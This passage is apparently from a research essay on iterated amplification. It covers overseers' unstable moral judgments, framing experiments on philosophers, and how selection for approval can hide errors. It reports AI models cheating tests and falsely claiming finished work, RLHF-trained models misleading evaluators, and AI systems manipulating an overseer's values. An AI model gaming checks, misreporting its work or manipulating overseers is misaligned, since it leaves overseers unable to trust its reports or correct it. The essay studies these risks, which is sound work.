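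The assumption fits new moral questions less well. "May we drown a simulated resident to improve a forecast?" is short, and the official understands every word. Yet she might watch the simulation for forty years without learning whether the resident's suffering counts. A team could collect ten thousand verdicts on the question within weeks, and a model might learn to predict them very well. The model's training data would then cover the question well, even though people had no more experience of it than before. New moral questions therefore support premise 1 most clearly, provided that users or systems raise them.

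Manipulation depends much less on premise 1. Flattery, false urgency and photographs of smiling families exploit weaknesses that salesmen have known about for centuries, and they work on familiar questions too. Their strength may be new, since no human persuader has been able to try a million wordings on a model of one particular listener. In his reply to Collman, Christiano said the salient issue was whether outputs that machine learning has optimised strongly enough could lead H to act malignly. He thought such outputs would probably be causing trouble in the outside world as well.

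### How to tell whether a run has left experience behind

Nobody seems to have published the question log of an amplification run with real people over many rounds, so premise 1 remains a prediction. A developer with such a log could test it by drawing a few hundred questions from each round, hiding the round numbers, and showing the questions to people with long experience of the subject. For the river basin, these might be dam engineers, judges and officials who have resettled towns. Each would name the closest case they had handled, or the closest one with a recorded outcome. If the share of questions with no close case rose from round to round, the run would be moving away from human experience.

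These experts would need to see the whole plan, not just H's page. An assistant can describe a strange proposal in familiar words, as with the tower that keeps the village together, and an expert who saw only that description would name an ordinary resettlement as the closest case. The developer could also count the terms the assistants coined during training and check whether H can explain them without help.

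Retraining would help show whether the latest questions are unfamiliar to the model that imitates H, to H, or to both. If the model starts to disagree with H on those questions and retraining on fresh labels restores agreement, the questions were new to the model. If H still reverses its verdicts when questions are reworded without changing their meaning, retraining has fixed the model's problem but not H's. Unstable verdicts alone would not prove that a question is new to people, who also contradict themselves about familiar subjects such as inheritance and punishment. The developer would have to compare H's reversals on late questions with its reversals on old, disputed ones.

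A program trained to tell questions from later rounds apart from ordinary ones would be a poorer test, because it might distinguish them by writing style alone. H's confidence would also be a poor test, since a fluent summary can make a strange plan feel familiar.

The result would probably depend largely on what the system is for. Twenty rounds of amplifying an assistant that drafts town budgets might never produce a question that an experienced treasurer would find strange. Christiano and colleagues' examples, transit systems and economic policy, have results that people can recognise even if the plans are too large for anyone to follow. Premise 1 is strongest for systems that people ask to redesign how they live, or to decide which new kinds of beings matter morally.

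## Human judgment on unfamiliar moral questions

Premise 2 is that H's verdicts on unfamiliar questions often depart from the endorsed standard. New moral questions are a good test of this premise because H can judge them wrongly even when the assistants are honest and H understands everything on the page.

### A game with creatures in it

In an online discussion about human weaknesses that AI designers should plan for, Dai imagined someone playing a game on a very powerful computer. The player discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. May the player shut the game down?

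Most people would probably hesitate, because shutting the game down looks like killing the creatures. Dai then changes the case one detail at a time. Suppose the player saves the game before stopping it, which seems more like putting the creatures to sleep. Now suppose the player saves the game but never means to resume it. The stored file is the same, but creatures that nobody will ever wake are hard to distinguish from dead ones. Finally, suppose the player cannot save the game but knows its seed, the number from which the computer generated all the game's random events. Anyone who entered the seed again would recreate the same creatures. It is unclear whether keeping the seed counts as keeping them alive, or whether it matters that nobody plans to use it.

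The last variations involve copies. The same creatures may appear in every run of the game, and many other copies may be running across the galaxy, including some that the player knows will run forever. In another variation, two identical copies are running on one computer, and the player wants to stop one. Dai also asks what the player owes the creatures in general, for example whether to prevent their suffering or give them happier lives than they would "naturally" have.

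Intuitions about killing probably fail here because they formed in a world where several losses always happen together. When a person dies, their experience stops, their plans fail, nobody exactly like them remains, and nobody can bring them back. The game separates these losses, and people get no practice in ordinary life at weighing them one by one. The river-basin official could face the same problem in routine work. Suppose she runs the simulation of the basin's 60,000 residents on two machines, to guard against hardware faults, and an assistant suggests switching one off to save electricity. She may be deleting a backup or ending 60,000 lives, and she has never handled a case that would help her decide which.

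People might rely on a principle when intuition fails. One participant in the discussion applied the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's objection to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge, thoughts and perspectives. The participant concluded that the player may not simply shut the game down, but may save and stop it if there is some chance of resuming it. The participant also considered identical copies expendable if someone needs the resources, though probably not just for fun, and was unsure about the seed.

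Dai replied with two more cases. Aaronson's reason for protecting a mind is that destroying it deprives the rest of society of something irreplaceable. Dai first imagined a universe containing only two isolated computers, with one creature in each. One creature can press a button that blows up the other computer and earns it a small reward. It never had access to the other creature's thoughts, so it loses nothing by pressing, and pressing seems permissible under the principle. Dai then supposed that the first creature can read the other's experiences, and that the other is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Under the principle, the first creature now shouldn't press, and the other's suffering has no bearing on the decision. The participant answered that the principle was meant for realistic situations, not all imaginable ones. This is a fair defence of a rule of thumb, but it doesn't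 help an overseer whose assistants have made the imaginable situation real. Dai's own tentative view was that the answer depends on whether the creatures have more good or more bad experiences ahead of them, but he said he was really unsure.

H might try to avoid doing wrong by refusing to shut anything down. But Dai notes that if stopping the game is permissible, keeping it running could waste a lot of resources that might have created more value elsewhere. Refusing could also prolong the simulated residents' suffering, if they can suffer and are drowning in the forecast. Saving the simulation and pausing it is a better default, since H can still change her mind. But this is safe only if an indefinite pause does no wrong, which is one of the questions H can't answer. It also doesn't settle whether the official should run the next forecast.

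The example only partly supports premise 2. It shows that H's intuitions offer little guidance on a question that a late round could plausibly raise. To show that H's verdict would be wrong, one would also have to know that H would reject it on reflection, and in some versions of the case H might find either answer acceptable.

### Gut reactions and explicit reasoning

Dai devised the game in reply to a commenter called cousin_it, who disagreed with his description of moral and philosophical reflection as a safety mechanism built into humans. In cousin_it's view, reflection diverges, and low-level instincts are the safety check. For example, a person may reason their way to a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, but their gut tells them that killing so many people is wrong.

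Dai answered that gut instincts were trained on very narrow data, so nobody should trust them outside that range. Both points seem right, because they concern different cases. Mass killing is well within human experience, so a strong revulsion against it deserves more weight than a clever argument for it. A gut reaction to the seed on a slip of paper, which is outside that experience, may reflect only how much the seed looks like a saved file. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but he saw no alternative to learning to do it better, perhaps with help from AI.

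Evolutionary debunking arguments, like the one that ended the official's concern for the townspeople, are another reason to distrust some gut reactions. Dale and Saad compare the effect of these arguments to learning that a pill caused one's belief that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but one no longer has grounds for holding it. But these arguments don't clearly favour reflection over gut reactions, because some apply only to particular values, such as retribution or favouritism towards one's own species, while others apply to all moral values, including the ones that people reason from.

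A third participant, who wrote an AI alignment newsletter, expected quick, intuitive value judgments to be horribly wrong outside current environments, but was more hopeful about explicit reasoning because it had worked in unfamiliar conditions before. Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with. But he thought it could still be wrong very often in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach correct judgments. Explicit reasoning also has a weaker record of success in ethics than in engineering, where bad reasoning usually shows in the results.

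Dai later suggested that intuition and reasoning should act as safety checks on each other, so that a person feels confused when they disagree. Suppose that on a familiar yes-or-no question H's reasoning is wrong 20% of the time and H's intuition 30% of the time, independently. They agree 62% of the time, and when they agree they are wrong only about 10% of the time. If H's intuition is no better than a coin toss on an unfamiliar question, they are wrong 20% of the time when they agree. That is no better than reasoning alone, so the check helps least on unfamiliar questions, where H most needs it.

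Checking intuition against reasoning is even less useful if their errors are not independent. Dai notes that motivated thinking can push both in the same wrong direction, and that one can be confident enough to override the other. He adds that even when the check works and H feels confused, it isn't clear what the safe response is.

### Experiments on moral philosophers

Researchers can check whether people's moral answers stay the same when only the wording or order of the questions changes, even though nobody can mark an answer about the game right or wrong. Professional philosophers are useful participants because they have more training in moral reasoning than almost any overseer would.

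Much of this research uses two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such cases in varying order to philosophers and two comparison groups, and found that the order affected judgments by a similar amount in all three groups. Schwitzgebel's *A response to critiques* (2015) reports that 73% of the philosophers rated the two cases the same when they saw a Push-type case first, compared with 54% when they saw a Switch-type case first.

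The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it, and is a standard explanation of why Push seems worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 46% after seeing Push first. When the experimenters also ordered a second pair of cases, about moral luck, to shift opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a philosophy PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

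In response to this study, Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argued that people who judge cases one after another may be learning from the earlier ones, which would be rational. Regina Rini found it odd that philosophers would generate new reactions to cases they had taught for years when they could remember their old answers. She suggested that some had never formed a stable view, and that this would do little harm if they knew it.

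Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, partly to meet Rini's objection. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. Participants then chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read how many would "be saved" and others how many would "die", although the outcomes were the same.

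| Measure in the 2015 study | Result |
|---|---|
| Philosophers choosing the gamble, "die" or "saved" wording | 79% or 32% |
| Non-philosophers choosing the gamble, "die" or "saved" wording | 83% or 43% |
| All participants rating Push and Switch the same, Push first or Switch first | 45% or 24% |
| All participants rating Drop and Switch the same, Drop first or Switch first | 70% or 46% |
| Philosophers endorsing double effect, Push or Drop first, or Switch first | 62% or 59% |

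Participants rated each trolley case from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Presenting Switch second instead of first moved its average rating from 3.2, on the good side of the scale, to 4.2, on the bad side.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no group of philosophers who resisted these effects. Those who knew the cases well, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. This weakens Rini's suggestion that philosophers know when their views are unstable, although she replied that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable on a questionnaire.

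The difference between 79% and 32% gives a rough lower limit on how often the philosophers were wrong. The two groups were assigned at random, so at least 47% of philosophers would presumably have answered differently if they had read the other wording. If each of these philosophers has one answer they would endorse, they get one of the two wordings wrong, so the average error rate across both wordings is at least 23%. The true rate could be much higher, because this calculation leaves out philosophers who are wrong under both wordings and those whose answers shift in the opposite direction.

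But the calculation assumes that only one answer is endorsed, which is doubtful for the disease case. The two programmes save the same number of people on average, so a sensible person could find both acceptable and choose based on the wording. People might also read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think this unlikely, partly because the choice changed when the same wording came second. The order effect on Switch is harder to excuse because it concerns whether the act is good or bad.

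As the last row of the table shows, the 2015 study did not reproduce the earlier effect of order on philosophers' principles. But 32% of philosophers who saw Drop considered harm done face to face better than impersonal harm, compared with 22% of those who saw Push, so some influence on principles remained. In his reply to the critics, Schwitzgebel called the two studies "hardly decisive".

Later work suggests that the effects are real, although often smaller. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople in a preregistered experiment. In one scenario, a man could divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman, and the question mentioned either the five who would be saved or the one who would be killed. Across all scenarios combined, framing affected both groups, and the difference between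 them was not statistically significant. When the scenarios were analysed separately, only the disease-type case clearly affected philosophers, while both that case and the shark case affected laypeople. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the shark result would no longer be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 146 experiments, which had 49,564 participants in total. Ratings differed between positive and negative wordings by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect. The corrected figure suggests that wording influences people's judgments but doesn't usually determine them. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read the more favourable wording would give a higher rating than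 a random person who read the other about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and those only slightly. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin et al., 2019) disputes his estimates and argues that framing would be a problem even if they were right. The Experimental Philosophy Blog cautions against grouping framing effects with claims that trivial influences, such as a hot cup of coffee or a dirty desk, transform people's judgments. The priming studies behind those claims have since lost credibility.

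People also change their answers when the question stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked participants to judge the same acts in a series of life-and-death dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart, and found that some people's judgments changed between sessions. According to an account of the study on the philosophy blog Imperfect Cognitions, *How stable are moral judgments?* (2022), these judgments were not noticeably less stable than those in a sample of other moral questionnaires. This suggests that the changes were not just due to the dilemmas being unusually difficult. Judgments can also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) presents evidence that moral judgments can completely reverse from one task to another, and supports the view that people sometimes construct them on the spot, much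 as they construct preferences between products.

All this counts against the idea that H already has an answer to every moral question and only has to report it. It also shows that even honest assistants can't avoid influencing H, because they have to choose what to put first in a summary and how to word the outcome. Much of this effect will average out if they vary the order and wording at random, but always leading with lives saved will bias every label in the same direction.

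The experiments provide less evidence about unfamiliar questions. In the 2015 study, 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem, but they did no better than those who didn't. This result is no evidence that unfamiliarity makes the effect worse, though one could argue that experts who waver on a puzzle they have taught for years will waver more on the seed or the duplicate simulation. If H were equally unsteady about old and new questions, H's errors would be a constant fault rather than drift, unless selection later concentrated them. A better test would ask the same people about ordinary promises, trolley cases and simulated minds, each in two orders, and compare the shifts. None of the studies above did this, and it is unclear whether anyone has.

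### Whether more reflection would help

H's endorsed standard is a verdict after reflection, so it matters whether reflection would settle these questions. In the 2015 study, half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others over the trolley cases, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 for the first one. Fewer of them rated the two cases the same (39% compared with 54% of the others), but the order and framing effects did not shrink. This is a poor test of what a month of reflection would do, because serious reflection usually involves hearing other people's objections and returning to the question on another day.

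Philosophers often describe serious reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for a state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together. The person adjusts each in light of the other, and the result may depend on where they start. Suppose the official first considers the two identical simulations on neighbouring machines. She decides that stopping one is harmless and adopts the principle that exact copies add nothing. When she learns that another office is running the same forecast, she has no objection to shutting hers down. If she instead begins with a single simulation whose residents are enjoying their lives, she decides that every running life counts, and later refuses to stop either of the duplicates. In both cases her views fit together, and she can defend them.

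The best reply is that she can go back, take the cases in the other order and ask why her answer changed. In the 2015 study, people who read about a disaster in one wording and then a similar disaster in the other gave less lopsided answers the second time, so seeing both wordings may partly correct for the effect of either one. Schwitzgebel also agrees with Horne and Livengood that a single exposure probably has no lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs. Designers could also give the cases to several people in different orders and rely only on the conclusions that all of them reach. This would work well for questions on which people converge. For other questions, it would show that H has no single endorsed verdict, which is useful to know but doesn't decide what the system should learn.

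A more ambitious approach is to ask what H would want with full information. One option Dale and Saad list is that designers might aim at the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned properly. Philosophers had already debated accounts of this kind as theories of what is good for a person. J. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), argued that a person may respond differently to the same facts depending on how they are represented. The disease experiment is a small example, since both groups had the same information. More facts wouldn't help H choose between the two descriptions.

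David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) concerns knowledge that comes only from experience. A participant in the discussion with Dai gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it, although he must already have known that it was very unpleasant. A person may therefore need to have lived two ways of life to compare them. Sobel argued that nobody can hold all this knowledge at once. Someone who has lived in twenty cities can't also know what it is like to have known only one valley. Wiping their memory between lives only delays the problem, because they must eventually remember all the lives together and judge them from a single point of view.

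Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Taking in so much information would change a person's character and concerns, and it is not obvious why the changed person's verdict should have authority over the original person. The philosopher Peter Railton had proposed asking what the informed person would want their ordinary self to want, which at least stops them from simply imposing their new tastes. Rosati did not think this was enough, since the ordinary person may still have no reason to accept the advice.

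These objections are much weaker against a standard that asks only for adequate information. The official can learn enough about floods and compensation without living every possible life in the basin, and learning it won't make her a different person. Christiano also pointed out in the discussion that an idealised person could choose to have the experiences they think would improve their views. The objections are more serious for the simulated residents, because adequate information might include what it is like to be one, or whether it is like anything at all, and the official can't find that out by becoming one.

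In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith asks whether any way of idealising a person has special authority. One version of the official might think for a thousand years, another might consult everyone in the basin, and a third might enhance her own intelligence. If they disagree, she needs a reason to follow one of them, and her present values may not provide one. Asking an idealised self which idealisation to use would be circular. Carlsmith concludes that people can still be wrong about how to get what they already value, and can choose how much authority to give different processes and hypothetical advisers. But he doubts that idealisation provides a privileged standard that would settle that choice.

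One answer is that the versions may agree on most things that matter. If all of them would condemn drowning a suffering resident to save a little electricity, the official doesn't need to know which one has authority. How often they would agree is an empirical question, but agreement seems likely about cruelty and much less likely about whether an unused seed keeps anyone alive. For premise 2, the clearest errors will therefore be those that H would reject on any reasonable form of reflection. Where different forms of reflection disagree, calling H's verdict an error may not mean much, although the next system will still learn that verdict.

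Dai argues more generally in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future appears to require correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find very hard. Designers could solve the important problems beforehand and program in the answers, understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it, or have AI systems learn it from people. Humanity could also halt technological progress for a long period of reflection, or rely on corrigible systems to protect the people who care about getting philosophy right until someone succeeds. Dai considers all of these difficult. Iterated amplification would mostly learn its reasoning from people, so it would inherit any flaws in how H thinks about the game.

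The newsletter writer gave the best reply in the earlier discussions, arguing that people have reached little consensus about what is good after thousands of years of effort, so it seems unreasonable to demand that designers settle the matter now. AI systems will probably do philosophy better than people at some point, and if safety improves along with capability, designers can leave these questions for later. Dai thought this made sense but wanted researchers to acknowledge that somebody would eventually have to solve the problem. He added that human thought so far is a tiny fraction of the thinking the universe could support, so past failure is weak evidence that the questions are out of reach.

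Postponing the questions works only if philosophical ability keeps pace with other abilities. Dai illustrates the risk with a world that has not yet invented nuclear weapons. Someone there builds an AI system that faithfully serves its users, is extremely good at designing such weapons and is only slightly better than humans at other tasks. If more than one country gets access to it, the weapons arrive sooner and everyone is worse off, although nobody wanted this. In the river basin, the assistants could become excellent at simulating residents long before they can help decide what the residents are owed. The official could still postpone the hardest decisions by saving simulations and declining to run the cruellest forecasts. But she would have to notice the moral question first, and she might not, because the request to switch off the second machine may reach her as an item in a list of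 energy savings.

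## Plans and arguments selected to win approval

Premise 3 is that selection increases the share of questions and answers on which H errs. Suppose assistants write many lists of energy savings for an official, she approves the ones that seem to raise no difficulty, and the next system learns to write lists like those. Lists that hide a moral question will then tend to replace lists that state it openly, so she will overlook more and more of these questions even though her judgment is no worse than before.

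### How approval selects for hidden errors

Suppose the assistants draft 1,000 plans for the river basin, and 100 of them have a serious flaw. The official notices the flaw in 80 of these and rejects them, leaving 920 plans, 20 of them flawed. Her review has cut the share of flawed plans from 10% to about 2%. But she can't see the remaining flaws, so neither she nor a colleague with the same blind spots would find them in a second review.

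The flaw may also help a plan win approval. Perhaps the 20 plans look cheaper because they leave out the cost of maintaining the levees, and from now on she approves such plans twice as often as sound ones. If each new system produces plans in the proportions she approved, the odds of this flaw double in every round. After five rounds, about 42% of the plans have it. This can happen without any assistant knowing about the missing cost or intending her to overlook it.

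When the official picks the plan she rates highest, searching through more plans gives her a better plan but also makes her overrate it more. Suppose her rating of each plan includes a random error that is typically as large as the real differences in quality between plans, and call that typical size one unit. If she picks the highest-rated of ten plans, it will on average be 1.1 units better than an ordinary plan, and she will overrate it by another 1.1 units. If she picks from 10,000 plans, both figures rise to about 2.7.

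That calculation assumes that her errors follow a bell curve, so that huge ones almost never happen. Suppose instead that one plan in 1,000 has some feature that makes her rate it above every other plan, whatever its merits. A search through ten plans will probably not find such a plan, but a search through 10,000 almost certainly will, and the winning plan may then be no better than average.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do safety research for people to review. Even if the systems don't sabotage the research on purpose, training on human feedback pushes it towards whatever looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors are mostly ones reviewers are unlikely to catch. The systems may also make mistakes that reviewers have no practice in spotting because they don't resemble human mistakes. AI systems can produce so much work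 that reviewers have to hurry.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own, but it cites test results published by the developers of two AI models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The paper acknowledges that people can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily. The figures are therefore evidence that AI systems report successes they haven't achieved, but not that reviewers believe them.

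In most fields, later events expose errors that reviewers missed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and they abandoned the idea only after experiments and then the theory of relativity. The paper argues that safety research can't count on such correction, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Iterated amplification has a milder version of the problem. If someone built the levees, the missing maintenance cost would become apparent within a few years. But nobody carries out the plans that H judges during training, so no outcome ever contradicts her approval, and the next system learns from it.

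How much of this applies to iterated amplification depends on the distillation step. If each new system only imitates the answers that H and the assistants gave, nothing rewards it for finding answers that H overrates. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, subjectively rates a system's incentive to exploit its overseer as high if the overseer's feedback is the training signal, and low under imitation-based amplification. A system trained by imitation even has a reason to avoid asking its copies questions that are likely to make them fail. But FAR.AI rated its ability to exploit those copies as high, because it knows their weaknesses, and warned that one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

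An imitation scheme can still involve selection. H may ask for ten plans and choose one. A developer may discard training runs whose results H disliked, or may reward the assistants for approval because imitation alone improves them too slowly. The next system imitates whatever was selected, including any features that made H overrate it. Premise 3 therefore holds for iterated amplification to the extent that somebody uses H's approval to choose between candidates, which designers can partly control.

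### When a false belief looks like a changed value

H's verdict depends on H's beliefs as well as H's values. Suppose the official would give up a village only if this saved at least 50 lives on average. On their page, the assistants give a 10% chance of a disastrous flood, which would kill 1,000 people unless a reservoir is built on the village's land. At that chance, the reservoir would save 100 lives on average, so she approves it. The chance is actually 2%, so the reservoir would save only 20 lives on average, and she would have refused if she had known. Her values haven't changed, but she has a false belief about what the plan will do.

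The training record may not show whether H was mistaken about the floods or had been persuaded to care less about the village. The next system learns from the question and her approval, without the page she read. Suppose it can forecast floods accurately, and its training treats her verdicts as well informed. Her mistake about the floods will then lead it to infer that she would give up a village to save 20 lives, which is less than half her real threshold, and it will start to propose resettlements for small gains.

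*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a summary of research on training from human feedback, describes how such false beliefs arise. Human evaluators often see only part of what happened, believe the outcome is better than it is, and rate it too highly, whether or not the system tried to deceive them. In a late round, H sees one page about a plan with thousands of measures. If two plans are equally good, but H's page shows the drawbacks of only the first, H will prefer the second.

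False beliefs and changed values both count as drift, because the endorsed standard is a verdict that H reaches with adequate information, but they need different remedies. To check for a false belief, a developer could save the page along with the official's verdict, correct the flood forecast and ask her again. If she changes her mind, the forecast was the problem, and the developer can replace the label. If she still approves, her values may have changed, or she may just not want to admit a mistake. Better information won't restore changed values, and may only help her act on the new ones more effectively.

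This check only works if somebody knows the correct forecast. It would work well for a claim that engineers can verify within a week, but not for a claim about how a new kind of town will feel to live in after forty years. In that case, nobody may ever find out whether H was misinformed or had changed her mind about what makes a good town.

### Experiments on misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training for human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes people worse at judging a model's work. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained both with automatic rewards that stood in for human approval. People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers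 had three minutes to judge each answer, while ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved outputs | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Questions, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
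| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators didn't get lazier either. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Approval rose because the errors had become harder to see, which on its face is just what premise 3 predicts.

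A later ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the experiment. It reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model was not given the passages. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only favour arguments that sounded good. When the critics reran the training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

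The critics then fixed these problems in one of the three settings, general chatbot preferences, and used a newer model that could read the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose too. They did not repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

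Wen and colleagues answered in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies cut texts short in training because of limited computing power. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real evaluators, who don't have time to check every answer against a long document. The critics replied that the 2024 paper mentions neither choice and presents its set-up as standard practice.

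The original experiment and the rerun suggest that selection for approval favours the truth when the system can find it and the judge can check it, and favours persuasive errors when neither is possible. H's late rounds match neither case, because the assistants know the whole plan, as in the rerun, but H sees only one page, which is closer to the original experiment. A more useful test would train a fully informed model against a poorly informed judge and then try it on people. Neither the original nor the rerun did this, so the 2024 figures are weak evidence about how far selection would mislead H.

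The critics agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions. But they consider paid annotators an importantly different case. H resembles an annotator more than a user, because H's job is to judge the answer rather than enjoy it.

Newer studies measure only how well people notice the errors of an AI system that nobody has trained specifically against them. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants saw an answer from GPT-4, were told that such answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time and the participants' final answers were right 73–74% of the time, so the participants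 would have done as well by accepting every answer without research.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though the increase was smaller than for its right answers. Several participants explained that they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but these brought no overall benefit. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions would help a layperson towards the right answer. An overseer who asks an assistant where to look for its mistakes may face the same difficulty, even if the assistant answers as well as it can.

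*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested assistance on questions where a more recent model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. People saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People mostly gained by adopting correct suggestions rather than by catching errors, which fits the over-reliance on AI verdicts that Jain and colleagues found. Across the whole test, people without assistance were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

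These results support one half of premise 3 by showing that people have blind spots when they judge AI work and that AI help often fails to remove them. They don't show that selection concentrates errors in those blind spots, because nobody selected the AI answers for their success with these raters. Most participants were laypeople or freelancers working outside their own field. A dam engineer with a week for one chapter would surely catch more, and Recchia and colleagues caution that confirmation bias may be weaker among expert judges. But the same engineer would be closer to a layperson when judging a plan that no human expert can follow.

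### Helpful assistants and hostile ones

If H approves a bad plan because its harms are hidden, H would object on learning of them, because H's values have not changed. A bad moral argument, however, can change those values, so that H no longer sees anything to object to. Dai has described two ways AI could do this to people, one accidental and one deliberate.

In the accidental case, the AI is trying to help. Dai expects that an AI working out what people most want could in effect be searching for inputs on which their judgment fails. Suppose an assistant describes thousands of possible river basins to a model of the official, keeps the ones that score well and refines them further. Some of the basins that survive will be places she would love on reflection, but others will contain a detail that triggers a quirk in her judgment, like the feature that one plan in 1,000 has. Her ratings alone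 can't separate the two groups, because she rates both very highly.

The same can happen when she asks for moral guidance. If the assistant considers many arguments about what the present generation owes to people a century from now, and gives her the one most likely to settle her doubts, it has selected for persuasiveness. The chosen argument may well be sound, since sound arguments are often persuasive. But the more arguments the assistant considers, the more likely it is to find one that is wrong but very hard for her to resist.

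Dai also worries about AI systems that give people new powers or put them in new situations faster than their moral development can keep up, or that addict people more powerfully than video games and social media do. He grants that new technology would bring some of these problems even without AI, but thinks AI would make them much worse by default.

In the deliberate case, someone wants to change H's values. Dai imagines a world with many AI systems, some of which have their own goals or serve other owners. Each owner has an incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in a direction that suits the owner, even if the others lose more than the owner gains. In the river basin, a company that owns land above the dam might use its own AI to write reports and opinion pieces, knowing that the official's assistants will read and quote them. Even entirely loyal assistants could then pass the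 company's arguments on to her.

Dai argues that manipulating the official looks easier than protecting her from manipulation. The company can measure success by checking whether she now decides in its favour, and AI systems learn well when success is easy to measure. A defender has to train a system to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. The official could protect herself by refusing all outside contact, even with people who might be repeating what some AI told them, but she would also lose the conversations through which people improve their moral views.

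Dai sees a second imbalance between simple and complicated values. An AI system with a simple goal has an exact definition of what to instil and what to protect. Both tasks are harder for a system that serves a person with many values and real doubts about them. Dai considered whether AI systems might settle such conflicts by merging or cooperating, but he expected the terms of any merger to reflect each side's prior strength, which would put people with complicated values at a disadvantage.

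Critics in the same discussion mostly accepted the danger but disagreed about priorities. Christiano, who is himself concerned about unreasonably compelling arguments, agreed that reaching good conclusions is much harder than manipulating values. He described his disagreement with Dai as mild and quantitative, about how important and tractable the various problems are. The newsletter writer thought it more important to avoid a world of competing AI systems than to look for defences within it, but admitted that avoiding it seems particularly difficult.

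The asymmetry is probably weaker in training than in public life. The company's AI needs feedback on which of its attempts worked, and the developers can keep H's verdicts secret. It could still practise on similar people, or on a model of her. The defenders can also adopt rules that don't require them to recognise manipulation, such as limiting how much text any source may show H, or having H judge each question from evidence that other people have checked. Such rules would reduce the attacker's advantage, but they would also block some useful information.

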